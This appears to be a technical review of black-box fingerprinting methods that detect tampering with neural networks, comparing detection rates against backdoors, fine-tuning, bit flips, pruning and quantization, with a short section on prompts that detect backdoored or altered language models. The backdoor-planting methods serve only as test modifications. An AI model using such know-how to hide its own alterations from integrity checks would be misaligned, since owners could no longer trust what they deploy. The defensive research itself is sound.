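Many attacks favour one class. Suppose an attacker only raises the logit of a target class in a classifier with C classes, and the owner's samples cover the classes evenly. A sample flips if the target is among its K tied classes but isn't already on top, which happens with probability (K − 1)/C. With ten classes, that is 10% for K = 2 and 90% for K = 10, so tying more classes helps even more than in the table. If the attacker instead only lowers one class's logit, a sample flips only when that class is on top. The probability is then 1/C for every K, so tying more classes doesn't help.

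### How IBSF measures sensitivity

Bai and colleagues reach the same preference for large K by a different route. They compare the probabilities p₁, …, p_C that the original classifier returns for an image with the probabilities q₁, …, q_C from a modified one, using the cross-entropy

−Σ qᵢ log pᵢ.

Cross-entropy is the usual measure of error in training a classifier. An image's expected sensitivity is the average of this quantity over the modifications the owner might face. If E[Δpᵢ] is the average change in the probability of class i, then

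S(x) = −Σ (pᵢ + E[Δpᵢ]) log pᵢ.

They then assume that a modification is equally likely to move the nearby boundary in any direction, and conclude that the average change in every probability is zero. This leaves

S(x) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is the Shannon entropy of the original output, a measure of how evenly the classifier spreads its probability. If K classes have probability 1/K each and the rest have none, the entropy is log K. With natural logarithms, that is 0.693 for two classes, 1.099 for three and 2.303 for ten. Expected sensitivity is therefore higher at a tie between K + 1 classes than at a tie between K, which is the paper's main theorem. A second result puts the maximum, log C, at a tie between all C classes.

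The assumption that changes average out to zero is strong. A backdoor that pushes many images towards one class raises that class's probability on average. Random changes can break the assumption too. If a modification is equally likely to raise or lower the leading logit by 1 relative to its only rival, a probability of 90% becomes either 96% or 77%, which average 86%. At an exact tie, changes that treat the tied classes alike do average out to zero.

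A more basic difficulty is that cross-entropy doesn't measure change. If a two-class classifier gives an image 50% for each class, the cross-entropy is 0.693 whether the modified classifier returns 50% each, 60% and 40%, or 100% and 0%. An untouched model therefore gets the same score as a badly damaged one. Bai, He and colleagues describe sensitivity in terms of changes in cross-entropy loss in *Boundary Intersection Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, a differently worded abstract for the same work. Taken literally, that change is zero whenever all the classes tie.

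The conclusion survives if a better measure replaces cross-entropy. Subtracting the entropy of the modified output gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two outputs agree. If a modification adds a small amount δᵢ to each logit, the divergence is approximately

½ [Σ pᵢδᵢ² − (Σ pᵢδᵢ)²].

For independent changes with mean zero and variance σ², this averages ½σ²(1 − Σ pᵢ²), or ½σ²(1 − 1/K) at a tie between K classes. (This derivation isn't in the paper.) The flip rate has the same factor, 1 − 1/K. Sensitivity still grows with K but levels off. Between K = 2 and K = 10 it rises by a factor of 1.8, while log K rises by a factor of 3.3.

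Entropy is also an unreliable guide when classes don't tie exactly. An output with one class at 28% and nine at 8% has an entropy of 2.17, higher than the 2.08 of an exact tie between eight classes. But its top logit is 1.25 above the others, so a small modification wouldn't change the label. The theorem compares only exact ties, so an owner who ranks unfinished samples by entropy could pick the wrong ones.

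### Partial entropy, and why K should be at least 3

To craft a sample, IBSF starts from an ordinary image and by default selects the K classes that the classifier ranks highest for it. The search then adjusts the pixels to maximise the partial entropy

H(x) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, summed over the K selected classes only.

The search uses projected gradient ascent, as SSF does, with a limit ε on the total change to the image. If a classifier assigns three classes probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, the gradient of the entropy with respect to their logits is −0.24, +0.17 and +0.07. The search therefore favours pixel changes that lower the leading logit and raise the other two.

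Bai and colleagues write that when the partial entropy is at its maximum, the selected classes have equal probabilities and the other classes should be close to zero. The second property doesn't hold for K = 2 if the classifier has more than two classes. Each selected class contributes −p log p, which peaks at about 0.368 when p = 1/e, also about 0.368. Two classes at this peak give a partial entropy of 0.736, compared with 0.693 when each has probability 1/2. A search that reaches the maximum therefore leaves 26.4% of the probability with the other classes.

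Three classes cannot all have probability 1/e, where −p log p peaks, because their total would be 3/e, or about 1.104. Since −p log p is concave, equal shares give the largest sum for any fixed total. Each share is then at most 1/3, which is below 1/e, so the sum keeps growing until all the probability is used. The maximum is 1.099, at 1/3 each. The same reasoning applies to any larger number of classes K, because 1/K is then also below 1/e.

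A K = 2 sample can still be useful. No outside class can have more than 26.4%, so the two selected classes still tie for first place. If one outside class has the full 26.4%, its logit is only 0.33 below theirs, and a modification may move it into first place. The sample can therefore react to a third class, though the theory doesn't account for this. Dividing the selected probabilities by their sum before computing the entropy wouldn't by itself solve the problem, because two classes at 10% each would then score as high as two at 50%, even with a third class at 80%.

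At K = 3 the formula has the right maximum, but other inputs score almost as high. Three classes at 30% each have a partial entropy of 1.084, just 1.4% below the maximum, so a search that stops early may leave 10% of the probability outside the selected classes. Entropy is nearly flat around any tie. With two classes, a split of 51% to 49% scores only 0.0002 less than an exact tie, although the logits differ by 0.04. This gap prevents the sample from detecting the very smallest modifications, but it also gives some protection against false alarms, since rounding differences between processors are usually far smaller.

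### Tests of IBSF

Bai and colleagues used one network for each of three datasets.

| Images | Classes | Network | Values of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ResNet20 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 43 | Six convolutional layers and one fully connected layer | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 20 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | DenseNet121 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 100, 500 |

They made ten modified copies of each network with each of six methods. Two methods, BadNets and Trojan, planted backdoors triggered by a small square in the corner of the image. A third pruned 20% of the network and fine-tuned what remained, and a fourth flipped the single most damaging bit. The last two made much smaller changes. Degradation-S gave one training image a wrong label and fine-tuned every layer. The targeted attack relabeled one training image as a nearby class and fine-tuned only the last layer.

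For each detector, the researchers crafted 1,000 samples, drew one or five at random, and compared top-1 labels. They repeated the draw 100 times for every modified copy, for a total of 1,000 tests per modification.

The targeted attack on CIFAR-10 shows the effect of K most clearly. One sample detected it in 35.7% of tests at K = 2 and in 65.2% at K = 10. The second rate is 1.83 times the first, close to the 1.8 that 1 − 1/K predicts. Both rates are about 72% of the predicted 50% and 90%, which would be expected if the attack moved the logits enough to matter for roughly seven samples in ten. The two measurements fit the simple model well but are too few to confirm it.

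With five samples, IBSF detected every modification in every test when K was above 8 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, or above 6 on ImageNet. At a flip rate of 65.2%, five independent samples would all miss a modification in about five of 1,000 tests, so the perfect score on CIFAR-10 may be rounded.

#### The comparison with SSF and PublicCheck

Bai and colleagues ran both rival detectors themselves. They used the released code for SSF with its default settings. *PublicCheck* looks for boundaries between two classes, and to run it they trained image generators on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and used a ready-made one for ImageNet.

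At K = 2, IBSF performed about as well as *PublicCheck* with one sample. At K = 10, its detection rate for the targeted attack was higher than that of *PublicCheck* by 132% on CIFAR-10, 89% on GTSRB and 47% on ImageNet, which implies a rate of about 28% for *PublicCheck* on CIFAR-10. Against the Trojan backdoor, SSF beat IBSF at K = 2 by 3.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on GTSRB. Bai and his co-authors attribute this to the attack's large changes to the last layer, where SSF is most sensitive. IBSF overtook SSF as K increased and led by up to 16.7% on CIFAR-10 and 18.5% on GTSRB at K = 10.

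The results for five samples probably understate SSF. Its samples came in groups of ten, chosen to activate different neurons within each group, but the test broke up these groups by drawing five samples at random from the whole pool of 1,000. When He and colleagues kept complementary samples together, they needed 2.5 to 4 times fewer queries than with random picks. This problem doesn't affect the results for one sample.

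AID and DBFW would have been closer comparisons, because both even out the probabilities of all the classes, much as IBSF does when K equals C. Bai and colleagues argue that partial entropy is a more efficient objective than their squared-error formulas, but they did not compare IBSF with either method.

#### Crafting time

The times below are for one sample on one Nvidia RTX 3090 GPU. ViT-L-32, a vision transformer with 306.5 million weights, was the largest network tested.

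| Network and images | IBSF | SSF | PublicCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 s | 1.32 s | 0.69 s |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 3.91 s | 141.36 s | 17.12 s |
| ViT-L-32, ImageNet | 8.41 s | 193.21 s | 18.12 s |

Crafting ten samples for the vision transformer would take 84 seconds with IBSF and 32 minutes with SSF. Either is practical for an owner who crafts a small set once, but the difference matters more to someone who needs a large pool or has to craft new samples after every approved update. He et al. reported an average of 3.2 seconds per SSF sample in their experiments, so SSF's crafting time depends heavily on the network and the settings.

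### Steep boundaries

IBSF brings the leading classes close together but ignores how fast their order responds to a change in the weights. Let L be the top class's lead over a rival, and let g be the gradient of that lead with respect to the weights. A small weight change Δw alters the lead by about g · Δw, so the smallest change that can flip the label has length

L / ‖g‖.

An owner can reduce this length by making L smaller, as boundary methods do, or by making ‖g‖ larger, which is similar to what SSF does. Bai and colleagues argue that a good sample needs both a small L and a large ‖g‖, and they place SDBF samples near steep parts of the boundary, where the output changes quickly.

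The last layer shows why large logits indicate steepness. If a is the activation vector that this layer receives, the gradient of one logit's lead over another with respect to the layer's weights has length √2‖a‖, and a logit can be very large only if a is long or the weights or biases are large. SDBF therefore equalises the leading logits while keeping them large. These aims are compatible because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so three logits of 1 and three logits of 10 both give probabilities of one third each.

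Suppose the top class's logit exceeds a rival's by 0.01 on two images, whose activation vectors point the same way but have lengths 3 and 30. An attacker adds a vector of length 0.001 in that direction to the rival class's weights. This raises the rival's logit by 0.003 for the first image, which keeps its label, and by 0.03 for the second, whose label changes.

SDBF's approach is probably limited when all C classes tie. In standard training, the gradients for the last layer's class weights add up to zero, so they don't change the sum of the class weight vectors. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks that sum towards zero. The average logit therefore depends little on the image, and C equal logits can hardly all be large. A tie between fewer classes avoids this limit because the tied logits can be high while the others are low.

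SDBF also takes less computation than a direct search for steep gradients. SSF's objective contains gradients with respect to the weights, so the search needs second derivatives. Common software such as PyTorch also sums those gradients over all the images in a batch, which prevents the search from improving many images in parallel. SDBF's objective uses only the logits, so the search needs only first derivatives and can improve a whole batch at once. After crafting the samples, the owner uses the Max Boundary Coverage Strategy to select ones that are spread over different parts of the boundary.

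### Tests of SDBF

On ImageNet, Bai and colleagues tested single samples against nine modifications. The table shows the detection rates for four of them. "Unlearning" means retraining a classifier to forget part of what it learned. The fine-tuning used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

| Detector | Last layer fine-tuned | Unlearning | Backdoor | Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSF | 35.4% | 43.1% | 67.1% | 81.2% |
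| PublicCheck | 42.5% | 59.4% | 82.4% | 88.3% |
| MiSentry | 84.9% | 86.6% | 89.8% | 92.5% |
| IBSF, K = 2 | 56.3% | 68.8% | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| IBSF, K = 4 | 68.9% | 71.3% | 88.2% | 89.1% |
| IBSF, K = 10 | 88.7% | 89.2% | 91.2% | 91.3% |
| SDBF, K = 2 | 62.1% | 76.4% | 88.7% | 90.5% |
| SDBF, K = 4 | 83.2% | 85.2% | 90.4% | 92.6% |
| SDBF, K = 10 | 91.4% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 94.7% |

Against last-layer fine-tuning, the number of tied classes (K) matters more than steepness. Raising K from 2 to 10 adds 32.4 percentage points to IBSF's detection rate, while switching from IBSF to SDBF adds 14.3 points at K = 4 and only 2.7 at K = 10. An owner who already uses IBSF with a large K would therefore gain little sensitivity by switching. SDBF still needs fewer samples at K = 10, where the flip rates are 88.7% for IBSF and 91.4% for SDBF. At those rates, 99% detection takes three independent samples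 with IBSF and two with SDBF.

At K = 2, every rate for IBSF and SDBF is above 50%, which a strict two-class tie can't explain if the modification is equally likely to favor either class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and a large enough modification can give a class outside the tie the highest logit. The backdoor results also rule out an attack that raises only the target class's logit. Such an attack would flip about 0.1% of K = 2 samples, but IBSF detected the backdoor 84.9% of the time, so planting it must have changed many other logits.

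All the detectors scored between 90% and 94% on flipped bits, and K made no consistent difference. The flips damaged the network so badly that it could no longer classify properly, which makes this modification a poor test of any fingerprint.

Bai and colleagues ran every detector in the table themselves, including their own IBSF. They conclude that SDBF is more sensitive and efficient than earlier label-only methods. Hoque and colleagues' 2026 comparison is a check from outside the group.

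#### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training could in principle defeat SDBF. It teaches a classifier to label adversarial examples correctly, which makes the output change more gradually as the pixels change. SDBF looks for steep boundaries, so it may find fewer good samples if the boundary becomes less steep.

Bai and colleagues tested SDBF on two publicly available, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16. The networks correctly classified 92.44% and 93.25% of ordinary images, and 67.31% and 70.69% of images under a standard set of attacks. The only modification tested was last-layer fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and each test used one sample with K between 2 and 10. Adversarial training slightly lengthened the search and slightly lowered the detection rate at K = 2, but SDBF remained effective at larger K.

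Their explanation is that an adversarial example involves two classes, the true one and the one the attacker wants, so training against such examples smooths the boundary between two classes but doesn't explicitly smooth the places where three or more meet. This is plausible, though they call the investigation preliminary and leave the exact effect on the boundary for later work.

Another possible explanation is that adversarial training limits how fast a network's output changes with the pixels, but the output can still change fast with the weights, as a fingerprint sample requires. Measuring both gradients on samples with different K would help to separate the two explanations. The IBSF experiments included no adversarially trained networks, so it isn't clear whether SDBF's extra condition helped or whether any tie between several classes would have worked as well.

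### Extensions to language models

Language models usually pick each token (a word or part of one) at random according to its probability, so an unmodified model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and a near-tie would cause constant false alarms. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) searches for prompts that produce large outputs in the layer before the last. It records the 50 most likely first tokens for each prompt and treats any other token as a sign of tampering. On five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, one prompt detected fine-tuning, backdoors and compression in 43.4% to 100% of tests, and five prompts did so in at least 99.2%. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reverses IBSF's aim by searching for prompts with low entropy, where the original model strongly prefers one token, but whose entropy changes steeply with the weights. It sends each prompt up to 100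 times and checks whether the answers fit the original model at some temperature, the setting that controls how random the choices are. Five prompts detected the same kinds of modification in at least 96.39% of tests, with false alarms in 0.01% to 0.54%. Crafting 100 RESF prompts for a 7-billion-parameter model took about eight hours on two GPUs, because the search needs second derivatives and can handle only one prompt at a time. Both methods produce prompts that are far less natural than ordinary text. When the ESF search also had to keep prompts close in meaning to a real sentence, detection with five prompts fell to 93.4%.

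## Which modifications each detector catches

In Bai and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a single SDBF sample with ten tied classes detected last-layer fine-tuning 91.4% of the time. Hoque and colleagues measured a rate of 21.4% for SDBF on the same type of modification. Both figures can be right, because the detection rate depends on which modified models the testers use.

Hoque and colleagues therefore define the flip rate for a stated collection T of modified models. For an image x it is

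s_T(x) = Pr[ŷ_θ′(x) ≠ ŷ_θ(x)], with θ′ drawn at random from T,

where ŷ_θ(x) is the top-1 label that a model with weights θ gives the image. A detector's flip rate is the average of s_T over its samples.

Suppose T contains 30 models, five for each of six kinds of modification, and an image's label changes on 18 of them, a flip rate of 60%. Those 18 could be all the backdoored, quantized and pruned models plus three of the five with flipped bits. The flip rate would then be zero on the ten models in which someone had altered only the last layer, so the image would not help an owner who feared exactly that change.

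An owner could instead choose T first and then search for images with a high s_T. In their IBSF paper, Bai and colleagues mention a version that draws modifications from a chosen distribution and estimates the average change in the output. They consider the resulting search hard to carry out, so IBSF relies on a simpler assumption about the boundary. MiSentry, published the same year, uses actual modified models.

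### MiSentry's zoo of modified copies

Chaoxiang He (not the He behind VerIDeep) and seven co-authors presented MiSentry in *Towards Stricter Black-box Integrity Verification of Deep Neural Network Models* (2024). The eight include all five developers of IBSF. In Hoque and colleagues' description, the method works as follows:

1. The owner copies the original model several times and modifies each copy. The copies form a "zoo".
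2. A search starts from an ordinary image and adjusts its pixels so that the original's predictions differ as much as possible from those of the zoo.
3. The search uses meta-learning, a group of techniques for learning from several tasks in a way that carries over to new ones. Here each modified copy can serve as a task.
4. The search keeps the entropy of the original's output within a range typical of ordinary images, which makes the samples harder for a provider to spot.

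In its simplest form, the search maximises

(1/m) Σ D(f_θ(x), f_θᵢ(x)), summed over the m copies in the zoo,

where D measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are. The owner needs no theory of how modifications move the boundary, because the copies already contain the effects of real ones. The comparison also covers changes in any layer and of any size, whereas SSF's gradient describes small changes to the last layer. The price is computation. Hoque and colleagues used twelve modified copies per network, so a search step that compares the original with all of them has to run thirteen models.

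A search that maximises the average difference across the zoo can favour images that detect only the heavily modified copies. Suppose the zoo holds one heavily pruned copy and one barely fine-tuned copy, and a difference of 0.5 is enough to change the label. Image A gives a difference of 2.0 on the pruned copy and 0 on the fine-tuned one, an average of 1.0. Image B gives 0.6 on both. The search would choose A, which detects only the pruned copy, over B, which detects both. An owner who wants to catch subtle changes should therefore leave heavily modified copies out of the zoo or limit how much any one copy can add to the average.

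#### Modifications outside the zoo

No zoo can contain every change a provider might make. Bai and colleagues write in the IBSF paper that good samples must be sensitive even to kinds of modification unknown when the owner crafted them. MiSentry samples should detect new kinds to some extent, since many different changes can flip the label of an image close to a tie, and a search that uses fine-tuned copies may find images that pruning also flips. But a search over a dozen copies may instead find images that depend on quirks of those particular copies. A tester could check this by leaving one kind of modification out of the zoo, crafting the samples, and testing them on the missing kind.

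Bai and colleagues' 2025 comparison on ImageNet doesn't separate the kinds of modification in the zoo from the kinds outside it. A single MiSentry sample detected each of nine modifications between 84.9% and 93.8% of the time. The highest rate was for replacing the whole network with one of a different architecture, which is very different from a small weight change. This rate is weak evidence of generalisation, because networks with different architectures disagree about many images, and even SSF detected the replacement 82.6% of the time. The rates of 88.3% for online learning (updating the model with new data) and 86.6% for unlearning are more informative, because SSF detected them only 56.8% and 43.1% of the time. MiSentry did better than *PublicCheck* on eight of the nine modifications, and SDBF with ten tied classes did better than MiSentry on all nine.

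With the MiSentry group's test code, a tester could run a stricter check by building a zoo from some kinds of modification and measuring flip rates on the others. The code can produce sixteen kinds, according to its catalogue entry, Ecosyste.ms' *BIV Benchmark*. One freezes the last layers, so any retraining happens in the earlier layers, which SSF's objective leaves out. Another is knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs.

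### Flip rates on 270 modified models

Hoque and colleagues compared five detectors on nine combinations of network and dataset. The networks were ResNet-50, MobileNetV3 (a small network designed for phones) and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer). The datasets were CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, GTSRB and ImageNet. For each combination they made 30 modified models, five from each of six families:

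- **Last-layer fine-tuning.** Training at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ stops when one monitored prediction changes, or after 5,000 steps.
- **Targeted change.** The attacker picks one correctly classified image and redirects it to the nearest rival class, adjusting only the weights of those two classes and trying to preserve all other predictions.
- **Bit flips.** The attacker flips at most five bits in an 8-bit version of the network.
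- **Backdoor.** The attacker retrains the whole network on images that include the checkerboard trigger.
- **Pruning.** The provider removes the smallest 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the weights.
- **Quantization.** The provider stores the weights with 8, 7, 6, 5 or 4 bits.

The experiments used 500 crafted samples per detector for each combination, as well as 500 ordinary images. Each percentage for a family therefore summarises 22,500 comparisons between an image's original and new labels. The rows below are ordered by how often ordinary images reveal each family, from least to most.

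| Modification | SDBF | IBSF | PublicCheck | MiSentry | SSF | Ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer fine-tuning | 21.36% | 15.47% | 2.46% | 0.50% | 0.01% | 0.24% |
| Targeted change | 18.95% | 13.19% | 5.61% | 4.48% | 18.88% | 0.86% |
| Bit flips | 48.01% | 47.24% | 25.74% | 10.02% | 0.03% | 2.33% |
| Backdoor | 79.42% | 76.25% | 49.76% | 38.71% | 30.61% | 6.44% |
| Pruning | 62.04% | 61.39% | 40.84% | 28.06% | 9.68% | 11.61% |
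| Quantization | 66.39% | 61.04% | 51.72% | 43.02% | 18.76% | 21.09% |
| Average | 49.4% | 45.8% | 29.4% | 20.8% | 13.0% | 7.1% |

SDBF has the highest rate for every family, though its lead over SSF on targeted changes is only about 16 flips in 22,500. Small differences between detectors mean little because the samples are tested on the same 45 modified models in each family, and one unusually damaged network can flip many samples at once.

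Crafted samples have the largest advantage over ordinary images on the modifications that ordinary images are worst at detecting. SDBF samples flipped 89 times as often as ordinary images after last-layer fine-tuning, 12 times as often after a backdoor and 3 times as often after quantization. Part of this pattern is unavoidable. Ordinary images already flip 21% of the time after quantization, so no sample could flip five times as often. Still, an owner who is only worried about heavy compression could send twenty ordinary images instead of crafted samples.

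Some rows combine changes of very different strength. The quantization row averages severe rounding (4-bit weights, which can take 16 values) with mild rounding (8-bit weights, which can take 256). The bit-flip row may also include some effect of quantization. Hoque and colleagues flipped bits in an 8-bit version of each network. If they compared its labels with those of the full-precision original, as their definition implies, rounding alone could have changed some labels.

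#### Sensitive samples below the baseline

SSF samples were better than ordinary images at detecting backdoors and targeted changes, but worse at detecting every other modification. After last-layer fine-tuning, only two or three of 22,500 SSF comparisons showed a changed label, compared with about 54 for ordinary images. This is surprising because the method is supposed to find the images whose outputs change most when the last layer is modified.

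One possible explanation is that the log-probability version of SSF can favour confident images, whose predictions would change less often than those of randomly chosen photographs after a small modification. By contrast, a targeted change concentrates on the weights of two classes. Images that strongly activate the last layer amplify such a change, and the attacker preserves predictions only on the images used for checking.

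#### How the choice of models affects the ranking

The averages give equal weight to all six families, but there's no reason to expect providers to make each kind of change equally often. Without backdoors and targeted changes, SSF's average falls from 13.0% to 7.1%, below the ordinary-image baseline, which rises from 7.1% to 8.8%. If T contains only the two families that change only the last layer, SSF averages 9.4% and moves from fifth place to third, ahead of *PublicCheck* (4.0%) and MiSentry (2.5%). SDBF and IBSF stay first and second in both cases.

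#### Why MiSentry falls behind

In every family, MiSentry beat ordinary images by a factor of two to six but did worse than *PublicCheck*. MiSentry's limit on entropy explains a little of this gap. Hoque and colleagues measured a flip rate of 24.0% on ResNet-50 with ImageNet at the default setting, which keeps a sample's entropy between the 10th and 90th percentiles of ordinary images. Allowing the full range raised the flip rate to 26.8%, and narrowing it to the middle fifth lowered the rate to 17.6%. The widest setting still excludes outputs more uncertain than those of any ordinary image in the reference set, which could rule out ties between many classes.

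A related experiment suggests that near-ties matter more than the zoo. MAZE, a method that Hoque and colleagues designed to hide samples better, also searches for images on which the original disagrees with a zoo. It requires the top class to lead by more than it does in the least certain tenth of ordinary images, and it keeps the network's internal activations close to typical ones. The images it successfully altered had a flip rate of 7.19%, barely above the 7.10% for ordinary images. MAZE applied both restrictions at once, so the experiment can't show which one kept the flip rate low, but it does show that maximising disagreement with a zoo isn't enough by itself to produce a high flip rate.

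### What the rates mean in queries

The usual formula converts these flip rates into the number of queries needed for a 99% chance of detection. The table compares the subtlest family of modifications with backdoors.

| Samples | Last-layer fine-tuning | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 20 | 3 |
| IBSF | 28 | 4 |
| PublicCheck | 185 | 7 |
| MiSentry | 919 | 10 |
| Ordinary inputs | 1,917 | 70 |
| SSF | Tens of thousands | 13 |

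Each of these counts comes from applying the formula to an average over 45 modified models, which makes detection look easier than it is if the models differ. They probably differ a good deal, because the weights can move further in some networks than in others before the monitored prediction changes. An owner who sent 20 SDBF samples to each of the 45 fine-tuned models should therefore expect to miss more than 1% of them.

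The choice of detector makes little practical difference for backdoors, since even the least effective crafted samples need only 13 queries. With last-layer fine-tuning, some detectors would need too many queries to be practical. MiSentry would need about half as many as ordinary photographs, which require no crafting, and SSF would need far more.

### Checking the original claims

In 2018, He and colleagues wrote that customers could detect "arbitrary changes" to their models with over 99% accuracy, using fewer than ten queries. A year later, they reported a detection rate above 99.95%. At the 2026 flip rates, nine independent SSF samples would detect a backdoor about 96% of the time and last-layer fine-tuning about 0.1% of the time. Their claim is roughly right for the kind of attack they studied but, if the 2026 version of the method is faithful to the original, wrong for arbitrary changes.

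*PublicCheck* has a similar record. In an early version, *Integrity Fingerprinting of DNN with Double Black-box Design and Verification*, Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) claimed 100% detection of integrity attacks and compression with fewer than ten queries. At the 2026 rates, nine queries would detect quantization and backdoors more than 99.5% of the time and pruning 99% of the time, close to the claimed rate. They would detect bit flips 93% of the time, targeted changes 40% and last-layer fine-tuning 20%.

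Bai and colleagues claimed that SDBF is more sensitive than earlier label-only detectors. Hoque and colleagues' independent comparison supports that ranking, but its detection rates are much lower. Each cell below gives the rate from Bai and colleagues' ImageNet tests first, then Hoque and colleagues' average over nine combinations. Both groups used ten tied classes for SDBF and IBSF.

| Modification | SDBF | IBSF | MiSentry | PublicCheck | SSF |
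|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer fine-tuning | 91.4% / 21.4% | 88.7% / 15.5% | 84.9% / 0.5% | 42.5% / 2.5% | 35.4% / 0.01% |
| Targeted change | 92.7% / 19.0% | 91.5% / 13.2% | 89.5% / 4.5% | 65.2% / 5.6% | 50.2% / 18.9% |
| Bit flips | 94.2% / 48.0% | 93.9% / 47.2% | 92.3% / 10.0% | 92.8% / 25.7% | 91.2% / 0.03% |
| Pruning | 95.4% / 62.0% | 93.3% / 61.4% | 91.3% / 28.1% | 79.6% / 40.8% | 72.2% / 9.7% |

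#### Strength of the modifications

Modifications with the same name can differ greatly in size, which probably explains most of the gap for SDBF and IBSF. The bit flips in Bai and colleagues' tests severely damaged the network, while Hoque and colleagues selected flips that changed few predictions. Both groups fine-tuned the last layer at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, but Hoque and colleagues stopped so early that the change to their models was close to the smallest anyone could detect.

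Detection rates for nominally the same change vary even within one research group's work. IBSF with ten tied classes detected targeted changes 65.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 in the 2024 paper and 91.5% on ImageNet in the 2025 paper. Differences in the networks, datasets and attack details could all contribute to the gap.

Detectors also differ less on strong modifications than on weaker ones, because a change large enough to reorder most of the leading classes flips the predicted label of nearly any sample, as in Bai and colleagues' bit-flip tests. IBSF and MiSentry differed by only 3.8 percentage points in Bai and colleagues' fine-tuning test, but in Hoque and colleagues' test an IBSF sample flipped 31 times as often as a MiSentry sample.

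The flip rate of ordinary images is a rough common measure of how strong a modification is. The ImageNet comparison omits it, so its results are hard to relate to the others. Ordinary images flipped 5% to 6% of the time on He and colleagues' two poisoned traffic-sign models and 6.4% of the time on Hoque and colleagues' backdoored models, so the modifications were about equally strong by this measure. But randomly picked SSF samples flipped about 73% and 81% of the time on the poisoned models, judging by the query counts He and colleagues report, and 31% of the time on the backdoored ones. Something other than strength must therefore have reduced SSF's rate on the backdoored models.

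#### Different code and networks

Hoque and colleagues ran the official IBSF code, adapted the released code for SSF and *PublicCheck*, and wrote their own versions of SDBF and MiSentry. The IBSF figures are therefore the safest to attribute to the published method. SDBF performed well in their version, so any errors in that code probably didn't hurt its results much.

The low rates for MiSentry and SSF could mean that the methods are weak or that the versions tested were unfaithful. An unfaithful version is a particular risk for MiSentry because its results depend on which copies go into the zoo. MiSentry did far better in the ImageNet comparison, which was run by a team that included four of its eight inventors. Their involvement makes a faithful version more likely in those tests, but it also gives them a stake in the result. SSF was originally tested mostly on small networks, with seven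 layers for traffic signs and CIFAR-10. It considers only the last layer, so it may miss more in a deep network.

#### Limits on the images

Hoque and colleagues let a search move an image no further than ‖δ‖₂ = 5 from its starting point, where δ lists the change in every pixel value and pixel values range from 0 to 1. If the change is spread evenly across the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, each value can change by 5/√150,528, or about 0.013, which is 3.3 of the 256 brightness levels. In a 32 by 32 colour image, each value could change by 23 levels.

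A tighter limit than in the original experiments could stop a search before it reaches a tie. This probably did not happen often for IBSF and SDBF, since their samples flipped more than 75% of the time on backdoored models. *PublicCheck* had no such limit because it alters the compressed code from which a generator rebuilds the image, so the comparison that put it ahead of MiSentry was not entirely equal.

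The researchers also rounded every image to 8-bit brightness levels, as an ordinary image file does. This can move a balanced sample slightly away from its tie and lower its flip rate. But an owner who uploads image files faces the same rounding, so rates measured without it would be too high for most services.

### What each detector assumes about the modification

The search for samples relies on assumptions about the size of a change, its location in the network and the kind of effect it has. Some of the assumptions below are explicit in the papers, and others follow from how the samples work.

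| Detector | Size of the change | Location in the network | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSF | Small enough for a linear estimate but large enough to flip a label | Last layer | Weight changes with no preferred direction |
| Constraint solver (Docena and colleagues) | Within ranges the owner specifies | Last layer | A backdoor that raises the score of a known class |
| TamperNN, weight-noise images | Similar to the noise used for selection | Any layer | Small random changes to many weights |
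| TamperNN, adversarial examples | Enough to push the boundary past the sample | Any layer | Moves the boundary away from the starting image |
| PublicCheck | Enough to move a nearby boundary past the sample | Any layer | Affects the two leading classes differently |
| Pairs (Gao, Tang and colleagues) | Enough to move the boundary out of the gap between the images | Any layer | Moves the boundary in either direction |
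| AID and DBFW | Enough to reorder nearly tied classes | Any layer | Affects some classes more than others |
| IBSF | Enough to reorder the K leading classes | Any layer | Moves the nearby boundary in every direction equally often |
| SDBF | Can be smaller than for IBSF, because the boundary is steep | Any layer, with extra sensitivity in the last | Affects the K leading classes differently |
| MiSentry | Similar to the changes in the zoo | Wherever the zoo's copies differ from the original | Similar in effect to the zoo's modifications |

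A detector can work even when its assumptions are false, and it can fail when they hold. IBSF detects backdoors even though they favour one class, which violates its assumptions. SSF missed last-layer fine-tuning, which changes exactly the weights SSF considers, because the change was too small to flip its samples.

The assumption about size is the easiest for an owner to test. The owner can make a few copies of the model with the weakest modification worth catching, measure how often the candidate samples flip on each copy, and keep those that flip on most of them. This uses MiSentry's idea for choosing samples, but the candidates still come from IBSF or SDBF. The owner should then measure the flip rate on fresh copies, since the rate on the copies used for selection will be too high.

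Detection in every row of the table also requires the modification to change the label of some image that the owner can find. Cryptographic theory shows that an attacker can avoid this with backdoors that no feasible black-box test can detect, under standard assumptions about which problems are too hard for computers.

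## Who can run the test and what must stay secret

In most of the detectors described so far, the owner crafts the samples, keeps them private and sends them to the model. Customers who use the model through the provider's interface also want to know that nobody has changed it, but they have no copy of the original to compare it with. Wang and colleagues designed *PublicCheck* so that these customers could run the test themselves, which they call public verification. In private verification, only the owner or someone the owner trusts can run the test.

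He and colleagues count a dishonest provider with full read and write access among their attackers. Wang and colleagues compare their own method with this one, but wrongly describe private methods as assuming an honest provider. Private verification does assume an honest tester, because a customer who hears only the verdict can't check it. Hoque and colleagues state this assumption in their threat model, where the owner or a trusted auditor runs the test, the tester does not collude with the provider, and the stored samples are safe from theft.

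### What each kind of test keeps secret

| | Private verification | Public verification |
|---|---|---|
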